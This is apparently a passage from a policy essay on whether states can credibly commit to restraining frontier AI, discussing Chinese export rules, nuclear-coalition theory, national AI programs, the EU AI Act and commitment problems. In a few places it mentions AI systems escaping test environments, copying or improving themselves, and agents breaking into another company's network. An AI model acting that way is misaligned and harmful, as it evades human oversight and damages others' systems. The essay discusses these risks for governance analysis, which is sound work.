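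Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so strict licensing would disrupt the way they compete abroad. The draft therefore offers "automatic licenses" for open-source releases and exempts foreign customers who use a model over the internet. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, but points out that they could later use the licenses to delay or block releases. Automatic licenses for goods usually take ten working days, but nobody has used them for technology yet.

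The draft would completely ban exports of AI that is highly capable of escaping test environments or copying itself. It would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system for use in China.

### Who wants caution and who wants speed?

The CAC is the most visible advocate of caution. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance in September about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry had named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Their policy requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents but, unlike Amodei, has not proposed putting independent monitors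 inside companies.

The same agencies also promote growth. In November all three issued a plan to rebuild China's communication networks around AI. The planning agency and the industry ministry had signed the rules on human-like services. Because these agencies both restrain AI and promote it, the ministries can't be sorted into a cautious camp and a fast one.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might escape human prediction and control, but the framework's principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority. The framework is not binding, though a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) said regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

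The security services want protection against foreign AI, which could lead to stricter rules for Chinese developers or to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that concern about models like Mythos has already led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

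Companies generally favor speed, and some have warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation. A few also do safety work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites voluntary industry commitments and a press report, based on an unnamed source, that DeepSeek tests its models for "frontier risks". Colville says that ByteDance has expanded its safety testing.

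Scientists have made the clearest public case for limits. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese and Western researchers stated that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but rank them differently. Chinese scientists can advise officials but cannot campaign against a minister who ignores them.

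The evidence about all these groups is thin and comes mostly from speeches and finished documents, which appear after any argument between agencies is over. The public has not seen a comparable Chinese dispute in as much detail as the fight over how much early access Trump's June order should give officials. AsiaOne mentions reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, but it does not say which officials wanted this or how the companies responded. There may be no coalition for restraint within the Chinese government, only officials who worry about different products.

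### Would a Chinese promise be believable?

The argument that Beijing would be the more reliable partner is that it has fewer veto players, the people or bodies that must consent before a policy can change. An American president who promised a cap on training would need Congress to make it last, and the courts might strike it down. If Xi and the few people around him agreed to a cap, the ministries would have to carry it out, and no super PAC could punish the leaders for it.

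The platform campaign supports part of this argument, because it shows that Beijing can quickly impose a costly decision on its most powerful companies. But the leadership reversed much of the campaign just as easily once it wanted growth again. No legislature had to repeal anything, and no court could have held the government to its earlier policy. A training cap that rested on the same authority would be equally easy to lift, perhaps through an instruction that foreigners never saw.

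Even the publicly known cases in China are hard for outsiders to assess. Doubao told users it was closing its agents because of "product function adjustments" and did not mention the new rules. The CAC publishes the names of the chatbots it has accepted but not their test results. In the United States, by contrast, the dispute over Fable 5 led to a leaked letter, congressional testimony and public statements from Anthropic, and in the separate fight with the Pentagon, a judge described an internal memorandum. The institutions that slow Washington down also make its actions easier to see, and a foreign government may find that more useful than Beijing's speed.

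The difference between the two countries is smaller when Washington acts by executive order. Lutnick imposed the Fable controls and lifted them within 18 days, so a Chinese official would have had little reason to treat them as a lasting restriction. Beijing also has some reasons to keep a promise that do not depend on its institutions. If its leaders believe their own framework's warning about self-improving AI, a limit that also bound American companies could serve China's interests, and the two governments could discuss one in the dialogue they set up in September.

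For now, a promise to stay below a fixed amount of computing would be a poor test of Beijing's intentions. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by October 20, 2026. The largest had used about a fifth of that, because Chinese companies are short of chips. Until the shortage eased, a cap at that level would barely restrict them, and foreign governments could not tell whether the companies were obeying an order or lacked the chips.

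## Would the coalitions that gave up nuclear programs also forgo frontier AI?

A shortage of chips can look like restraint in smaller powers too, but a state that could not have built a frontier model has not shown restraint by going without one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* estimates that the United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data center capacity, and expects that most states will never be able to sustain frontier infrastructure alone.

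Solingen wrote about states in a comparable political position, the fence-sitters that had not firmly renounced nuclear weapons, whatever their capability. No published work appears to apply her coalitions to AI, and none of the 43 studies that Hatz reviewed seems to do so. The nearest attempt, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026), draws on nuclear strategy rather than domestic politics. Any prediction about AI from Solingen's theory is therefore an inference from a theory built for a technology with very different economics.

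### Why the theory may predict building

Outward-looking coalitions gave up nuclear programs because the programs endangered their trade and investment, and Solingen argued that they also saw little benefit in them at home. A national AI program, by contrast, could give the same groups most of what they want. Exporters hope for higher productivity, and investors want fast-growing companies to finance. Solingen also counted scientists, managers and technical professionals among the natural supporters of an open economy, and these people would build the models and use them first. She accepted that the state could play a strong role in opening an economy, so a government can sponsor an AI company and still be outward-looking.

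Frontier AI can appeal to both coalitions, whereas nuclear weapons divided them. Inward-looking coalitions can want a national model because it offers independence from foreign suppliers and contracts for domestic firms. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron proposed mobilizing about €50 billion over five years, and reaching a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, to keep the French developer Mistral at the frontier. According to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026), he called AI an economic opportunity for Europe, an argument aimed at exporters, but he also wanted to reserve part of the capacity of new data centers for European companies, which is close to protectionism.

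Macron leaves office in the spring of 2027. Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron ?* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, whether a government from Marine Le Pen's nationalist camp would treat his company as well as Macron has. Mensch answered that awareness of AI's importance crosses political lines. He has a commercial reason to say so, but French nationalists seem to have little reason to prefer Californian suppliers.

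Frontier AI also lacks the foreign penalties that turned importers against nuclear ambiguity, since nobody punishes a country for training a large model. The Biden-era export rule on model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, came closest to such a penalty. It would also have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, could buy, while exempting close allies such as France, South Korea and Britain.

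### Why a government might hold back anyway

The best argument that these coalitions would also forgo frontier AI is its cost. Solingen cites an estimate that a nuclear weapons program would have taken three-quarters of the spending planned in India's Fourth Five-Year Plan, which gave economic reformers good reason to object. National AI programs have been much cheaper, but mainly because they have not tried to match the leaders. Macron's proposal comes to €10 billion a year, less than 2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade of investment, which they consider unaffordable alongside rising defense budgets. A finance ministry that tolerates a small program might well oppose one of that size.

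A national model also provides less independence than its supporters suggest. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the supply chains, research and data behind AI. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) says only China and the United States can aspire to control every layer of AI, and recommends that other countries build on openly available models. Mistral trains on Nvidia's chips and, according to Dir.bg's *Mistral AI набра 3 млрд. евро за битката за европейския "суверенен AI"*, expanded its partnership with Microsoft in July.

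Washington offers access to American technology to countries that align with it. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, expects most national champions to be too small and warns that governments could spend a fortune rebuilding last year's technology. He would rather they contributed to trusted groups such as Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Helberg may be right about the waste, but the United States also has an interest in these countries buying American technology rather than competing with it. South Korea, Britain, the UAE and India have all joined Pax Silica, but so far all four have continued to fund AI of their own.

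Governments can also choose something between building frontier AI and simply depending on others for it. Chatham House suggests that middle powers specialize in one part of the supply chain until other countries depend on them, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chipmaking machines. Luxembourg has partnered with another country's leading AI company. The Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) describes a multiyear arrangement that includes a defense contract, and Luxembourg later became a shareholder in Mistral. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls such mixtures "partial sovereignty" and considers them the normal way for countries to build AI.

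Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that Europe stay behind the frontier but keep the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. They call this AI latency, by analogy with countries such as Japan that have the industry and plutonium to make a bomb but have not made one. A group of willing countries would adapt open models, share computing power and data, train specialists, and practice switching suppliers. They would agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction.

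Latency is the most plausible form of AI restraint for a middle power, and an outward-looking government could defend it as thrift. In Solingen's terms, it is a way to stay on the fence. But the comparison with Japan is flawed because a latent AI program has to keep up with the frontier. A country that can build a simple bomb will still be able to build one in ten years, and the bomb will still work. An AI team that stops at last year's level, however, may have an emergency model too weak to replace what the country has lost.

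### Five national programs

In five countries with available money or talent, there is little sign that exporters and finance ministries are trying to stop national frontier AI programs. They would be doing so if outward-looking coalitions treated frontier AI as they treated nuclear weapons.

| Country | Who wanted it | Public money and computing power | Main objection | Limit chosen or forced? |
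|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Macron, Mistral, large manufacturers, the military | €655 million announced in June 2026; €50 billion proposed | The state spends too little | Forced |
| South Korea | President Lee Jae-myung, Naver, LG, SK Telecom | About 530 billion won for the national model project | Some entries were not Korean enough | Forced |
| UAE | The ruling family, the state-linked company G42 | Little published; a planned 5-gigawatt campus | American worries about China | Partly a bargain with Washington |
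| India | IT ministry, start-ups such as Sarvam | About $1.25 billion over five years for all AI work | Applications are a better use of the money | Partly chosen |
| United Kingdom | Successive governments, technology advisers | Up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit | Cost | Partly chosen |

France has gone furthest. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announces a €3 billion investment round, led by Samsung, that valued the company at more than €21 billion. According to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*, the investors included the state development bank Bpifrance and a fund whose backers include the European Commission. The government is also a customer. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) reports a framework agreement with the armed forces ministry, and ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus*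 (2026) describes another, worth up to €140 million, for a group of buyers around the public investor Caisse des Dépôts.

French exporters have joined the effort rather than resisted it. At a Paris summit in December 2026, Mistral, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised joint AI projects, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). Solingen placed firms of this kind at the center of an outward-looking coalition. Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026) reports a claimed benefit of up to €150 billion a year, a figure that comes from the French presidency. Macron said that budgets and timetables were not yet settled, according to a Bloomberg account carried by UNN's *Європа більше не хоче залежати від США та Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026).

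Few of the objections in France are to developing frontier AI at all. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls the government's €655 million derisory next to American spending, and perhaps too late. The pope has criticized military AI, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that Europe's adversaries already use it (RTÉ, *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*, 2026).

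Mistral is limited by what it can afford. It borrowed $830 million, mostly from French banks, for a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, as Heise's *European AI Autonomy* reports. If each chip sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the center would need about 12 weeks to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that American bills use as a threshold. So Mistral could cross the threshold but not keep pace with companies that have many times as many chips. Mensch told the Financial Times that the new money would bring its computing power close to that of the Chinese laboratories, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

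South Korea and the UAE both accepted nuclear limits to protect their economic ties, so they are fairer tests than France, which was one of the first five nuclear powers and never gave up its weapons. South Korea canceled its weapons program under American pressure in the 1970s. In 2009 the UAE renounced uranium enrichment and plutonium separation in an agreement with the United States, then bought power reactors from a South Korean consortium.

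Neither has shown similar caution about AI. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. President Lee had already recruited his AI secretary from Naver and his science minister from LG, and both companies were among the five. The main public dispute was over whether the models were really Korean. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, which had used a component from a Chinese model, and the AI unit of the games company NC. South Korea's exporters are also among those that benefit most from the program. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

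In the UAE, a government research institute published Falcon 180B in 2023. It had trained the model on Amazon's cloud with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below GPT-4's total. American officials worried about the links to China of G42, a company chaired by the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. G42 then phased out Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. A year later the UAE and the United States announced the Abu Dhabi campus, where OpenAI is to operate part of the capacity.

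In both its nuclear and AI agreements, the UAE gave something up to get American technology. In the 2009 nuclear agreement it gave up the dangerous activity itself, while in the AI agreement it gave up a supplier and got far more computing power than it could have assembled alone.

The clearest argument against building large models came from India, where Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software exporter Infosys, said in 2024 that the country should leave them to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. An exporter would have to take this position for Solingen's theory to apply, but Nilekani objected to the cost, not the danger. The government went ahead with building a model after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a strong one could be made fairly cheaply. It chose the start-up Sarvam and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. If each chip averaged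 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is a generous assumption, Sarvam could perform roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. India has chosen to concentrate on applications and Indian languages, but it had too few chips to have much choice.

Britain came closest to changing its mind about building frontier AI. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce to develop national capability in foundation models. Within months the taskforce turned to testing other developers' models for danger, and it later became the AI Safety Institute. The next government canceled an £800 million supercomputer in August 2024, saying the money had never been budgeted. Neither decision became a lasting policy of restraint. The government revived the supercomputer in June 2025 with up to £750 million and set up the sovereign AI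 unit the same year. Britain also had frontier research throughout, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Argentina and Brazil, which renounced nuclear weapons together, have recently diverged on AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who favors open markets, has courted foreign developers, and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a large data center there. Brazil's more interventionist government adopted a 23 billion reais plan in 2024 that includes a supercomputer and Portuguese-language models. The contrast fits a narrower version of Solingen's theory, in which the most market-minded governments import AI and more interventionist ones build their own. But two countries are too few to establish this, and France and South Korea don't fit it well. Argentina is also helping an American company expand, which does little to slow frontier development.

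### European governments and the AI Act

A government without a frontier program can still restrain developers by regulating the models sold in its market. In 2023 the European Union was close to doing so with its AI Act. The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models too.

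Mistral, then a few months old, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the models underneath them. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. Germany also had a national champion, Aleph Alpha, whose investors included Bosch and SAP. Italy had no comparable developer, but its economy minister had met his French and German counterparts in Rome that October to plan cooperation on AI.

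In November 2023 the three governments circulated a paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, said publicly that Mistral was defending its business rather than the public interest. The Parliament also refused to accept the proposal.

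The December 2023 agreement kept the binding rules but made them lighter for most developers. Anyone selling a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data, though openly published models are exempt from some of these requirements. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risks. Their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The agreement also kept the codes of conduct, which developers can use to show that they comply.

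The three governments therefore won some of the details but not the principle. Macron complained days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. The governments' industrial argument soon looked weaker. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative. By that autumn Aleph Alpha, which Germany had used political capital to support, had stopped competing to build the largest general-purpose models because it could not afford to.

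Then, in July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. They got part of it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties on high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products like machinery, a delay of a year. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The companies did not get a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025.

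This history weakens the case that outward-looking coalitions will restrain frontier AI. The manufacturers and economy ministries that would have been expected to support international rules instead defended a start-up, some of them before it had much to lose. Macron does support some limits. In the November speech in which he proposed the €50 billion, he also asked for independent auditing and certification of models meant for children before their release. That would put conditions on one kind of product without slowing the training of the next model.

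### Who sells national AI?

Suppliers help explain why so many governments want their own AI capacity. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told officials in Dubai that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence, because its data contained its culture and history. He has since appeared with the presidents of France and South Korea and Britain's prime minister to announce new national computing capacity. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it expected more than $20 billion that fiscal year from what it calls sovereign AI, more than double the previous year's total.

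Nvidia has good reasons to build relationships with governments. Its largest customers are a few American cloud companies that also design their own chips, and the US government restricts its sales to China. When a government wants a national model, Nvidia gains new buyers, often telephone companies or start-ups with public support. Nvidia also owns shares in some of these buyers. For example, it invested in Mistral, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips.

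Governments also have their own reasons to want domestic AI. American models handle many languages poorly, and Chatham House reports that most countries consider national security a pressing reason to invest. But the supplier's offer affects what governments buy. A ministry advised by a chip seller is more likely to end up with a data center, even if its main concern is language. It could instead pay for better data and adapt an existing model, as Singapore has done with its SEA-LION program.

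Mistral also now sells AI sovereignty, and its pitch depends on continued training. According to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*, Mensch said that customers want a guarantee of better models a year from now, which the company can give only by training them itself. If the French government accepted a pause, it would be asking Mistral to break that promise.

Nuclear exporters once behaved similarly. In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment technology, and France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for separating plutonium. American pressure stopped the Korean sale, and the supplier governments then agreed on common restrictions. The United States now encourages its companies to export complete packages of chips, models and cloud services. Unless the suppliers agree on restrictions, exporters in the buying countries have no penalty to fear.

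### What the June cutoff changed

Washington cut off access once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that European bodies including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos ten days earlier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that the main international reaction was fear of an American "kill switch", which strengthened the case for national AI. Mistral's finance chief used that fear to attract customers. Solingen's theory might instead suggest that the exporters and banks hurt by such a measure would press their governments to accommodate Washington.

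The difference is probably that an undecided country in the 1970s could recover its access by accepting inspections. The June order applied to every foreign national regardless of their government's policy, so France could not have avoided it by giving up Mistral. To produce restraint, Washington would have to offer lasting access to countries that agreed not to build frontier AI, and those countries would have to believe that the next commerce secretary would honor the offer.

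Several European states are instead pooling resources. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new laboratory. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey had argued for a similar partnership, in which middle powers would build frontier models together. AI computing power in Europe is only about a tenth of that in the United States, but newer training methods might let data centers in several countries work on one model. Nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these methods at the scale of the largest models.

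Their argument is partly about safety. A country that only buys AI has no say in how developers train it, whereas members of a partnership could decide how much to test and how fast to proceed. They concede that a partnership would not favor safety by default. It would also add another developer to the race, with public investors who expect results. Seven governments that had paid for such a laboratory might understand the dangers of frontier AI better, but they would have more to lose from a pause than they do now.

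## Can a government make a credible promise of restraint when companies do the building?

Any promise a government makes about frontier AI, such as an American offer of lasting access to frontier models, would depend on the next government's willingness to honor it. Promises to limit development are harder to keep because private companies do the development. The government may change its mind, or it may want to keep its word but be unable to make the companies comply.

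### Why a sincere promise may not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can break a promise without having lied, changed its goals or learned anything new. In one example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best policy is to protect them, so they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the levees.

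The reasoning needs only two periods. Let S be society's welfare, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> what people do in each period, and π<sub>2</sub> the government's policy in the second. People choose x<sub>1</sub> partly on the basis of what they expect π<sub>2</sub> to be, so the best plan at the start includes this effect:

(∂x<sub>1</sub>/∂π<sub>2</sub>) × (∂S/∂x<sub>1</sub> + ∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub> × ∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)

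By the second period, x<sub>1</sub> is in the past, so a government choosing the best policy from then on leaves this term out. The two choices agree only if the term is zero. In Kydland and Prescott's account, even a policymaker who thinks carefully about the future has no reason to care about expectations that have already had their effect.

Suppose Washington promises to cap training so that Beijing will do the same. Once Chinese developers have stopped, Washington might gain by resuming, and Chinese officials can foresee this before they agree. The flood plain example fits a government's dealings with its own companies even more closely. If developers expect that no president will leave hundreds of billions of dollars of data centers idle, they will build them despite an announced cap, and the prospect of idling them will then make the president give way. A cap announced years ahead may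 therefore be less believable than a modest one that starts before investors finance the next data centers.

Kydland and Prescott also point out that a change of administration immediately alters expectations. A rival judging an American promise at the end of 2026 has to consider both the president making it and the one who will take office in January 2029.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can try to make a promise more believable. Leaders tie their hands when they set up a penalty they will suffer only if they break their word, such as punishment by voters. They sink costs when they spend resources in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later, whereas sinking costs mainly shows how much the leader cares now.

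Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more mechanisms. Installment costs are incurred later, whatever the leader does. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the leader can partly recover them through later conduct. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs also did so when they were low.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

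Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one and with domestic parties, agencies and interest groups at the other. The leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements the domestic side would accept. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so a small win-set makes a deal less likely.

Domestic acceptance, which Putnam calls ratification, covers much more than a legislative vote. If a government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labor unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. An AI company could similarly undermine an agreement that the Senate had approved, for example by publishing its best model's weights the week before a cap took effect.

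Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to cheat, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before he acted, so he could have cheated. But the other governments had worried less about his honesty than about his ability to get the policy past domestic opponents.

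Outsiders often find it difficult to tell whether a government broke a promise deliberately or was unable to keep it, and Putnam notes that a government may disguise the first as the second. Private developers would make this disguise easier, because a government could look away while a company trained a forbidden model, then blame the company. A rival that knew this might treat any company's breach as the government's own, even when the government was innocent.

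Veto players narrow the range of agreements a government can get approved at home, as the Senate's 60-vote threshold does for any federal AI law. But a future president who wanted to repeal such a law would normally also need a House majority and 60 senators. The obstacles that make an American promise hard to make would therefore also make it hard to withdraw, a protection that a promise from Beijing lacks.

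The same protection can become a problem when the technology changes. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so Congress would have to keep lowering a cap it set in 2027, and each reduction could require another 60 votes. Congress could let an agency adjust the cap instead, but an agency that can lower a cap can usually raise it too, and a president who disliked the cap could appoint people willing to do so.

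### What a successor can undo

| Instrument | What a successor must do to undo it in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Say something different | Only reputation is at stake |
| Executive order | Sign another order | Companies may simply wait for the next president |
| Statute | Win the House, normally 60 senators, and sign the repeal | Officials can grant waivers or fail to enforce it |
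| Treaty | Give notice and leave | The other parties may leave too |
| Physical limits | Obtain chips, power and buildings | Better algorithms reduce the need for them |

Whether a treaty should rank above a statute is debatable. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without another Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Legally, then, a statute may last longer. A treaty ranks higher here because leaving one is public and frees the other side from its obligations, which gives a later president a reason to hesitate. A treaty backed by a domestic statute would be stronger than either alone.

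Martin (2010) argues in *International Institutions* that these institutions can affect governments both by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. An AI treaty that the United States could leave on six months' notice would be a weak commitment. It might still be an informative signal, because winning 67 senators' votes is so difficult that a president would be unlikely to attempt it for show.

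Physical limits are the hardest to reverse because a successor can't use a data center that nobody built. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes one possible regime based on such limits. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under this regime, governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and send new chips only there. A new president could expel the inspectors quickly, but doing so would warn other countries.

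But these limits weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. A breach can also do permanent damage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterward, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A later government could reimpose the cap without being able to get rid of the model.

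### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see how companies affect a promise. A government promises restraint, and a rival must decide whether to do the same. The rival gains 3 if both sides restrain themselves, loses 5 if it alone does, and gets 0 if it builds. If p is the chance that the other side complies, restraint is worth 3p − 5(1 − p), or 8p − 5, to the rival. The rival should restrain itself only if p is at least 62.5%.

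| Situation | Calculation | Chance of compliance | Does the rival restrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 0.8 | 80% | Yes |
| Three companies, each with a 10% chance of breach | 0.8 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> | 58% | No |
| Three companies, each with a 3% chance of breach | 0.8 × 0.97<sup>3</sup> | 73% | Yes |

In the second row, the rival trusts the government as much as before but builds anyway. Two companies with the same 10% risk would leave compliance at 65%, just enough for the rival to hold back, so the number of developers matters as well as their reliability. Enforcement that cuts each company's risk to 3% makes the promise believable again.

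The example assumes that the companies' decisions are independent, but real companies watch each other. If all three complied or cheated together, with the same 10% risk of cheating, the chance of compliance would be 72% and the rival would restrain itself, though any breach would be three times as large. The example also treats every breach the same, whether it is a slightly oversized training run or a secret project.

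The calculation also leaves out time. If each company's 3% risk is per year, the chance that all three are still complying after three years is about 76%. Multiplying that by the rival's 80% trust in the government gives 61%, which is below the threshold, so a promise that is good enough for one year could be too weak for three.

The example has two other omissions, which matter more because they change the threshold itself. First, inspectors might catch a breach early. If that reduced the rival's loss from 5 to 2, the rival would need only 40% confidence, and even the 58% promise would be enough. Verification might therefore achieve more than stricter enforcement. Second, the example assumes the rival gains nothing extra by building while the other side holds back. If that gain were worth 2, the rival would need 83% confidence. If it were worth more than 3, the rival would prefer to cheat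 even if it were certain the other side would comply.

### Promises about using AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call such an attack "trampling". They worry that a country expecting to be trampled might first start a war to stop American AI development. American companies could keep building AI under this kind of restraint.

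They identify two main problems. The power-shift problem is that today's penalties may not matter to a country that AI has made far stronger. Foreign governments could do little to punish it, and a sum that seems large now could be trivial after rapid economic growth. They cite Powell (2006) on how an expected shift in power can lead to war even when neither side hides anything. The type-shift problem is that intentions also change, because new leaders take over or the same leaders become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

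A simple model in their appendix shows how demanding this is. A state that may be either restrained or aggressive sends a costly signal, and its rival then chooses between preventive war and waiting. If the rival waits, the first state becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and an aggressive state would gain V by exploiting that power. A penalty that applies only to exploitation can reassure the rival if it is at least as large as V. Costs that the state bears whatever it does later, whether sunk or in installments, can't reassure the rival, because an aggressive state would accept them to avoid the war and then exploit its power.

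They treat the type-shift problem similarly. Let q be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival will wait only if q is no greater than its loss from preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the loss from war would be a tenth as large, the rival would accept at most a 10% chance that the state turns aggressive.

Patell and Guest suggest modest measures first, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Stronger measures would put American property at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. It could also accept automatic penalties, like the clause in the 2015 Iran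 nuclear deal that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. They think Washington would be very unlikely to agree to anything of this kind today.

They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. A promise then only has to reduce fear enough to make war unattractive.

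Their paper also addresses the objection that companies, rather than the government, are the important actors. They reply that the government may buy these capabilities from companies or form closer ties with them, and that even if it does neither, adversaries may believe that such ties exist. They cite research that found Chinese military analysts consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, to American state power.

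This is a good answer for promises about use, because the government commands the armed forces that would carry out the attack. It does not work for promises about building, because a government can keep its own army from attacking and still fail to notice a training run at a private company. The evidence about DeepMind makes the problem worse, since a rival that sees companies as part of the state will hold Washington responsible for conduct it may not control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company based in the United States. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether anyone in Washington had ordered it.

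### Would the politics of restraint last?

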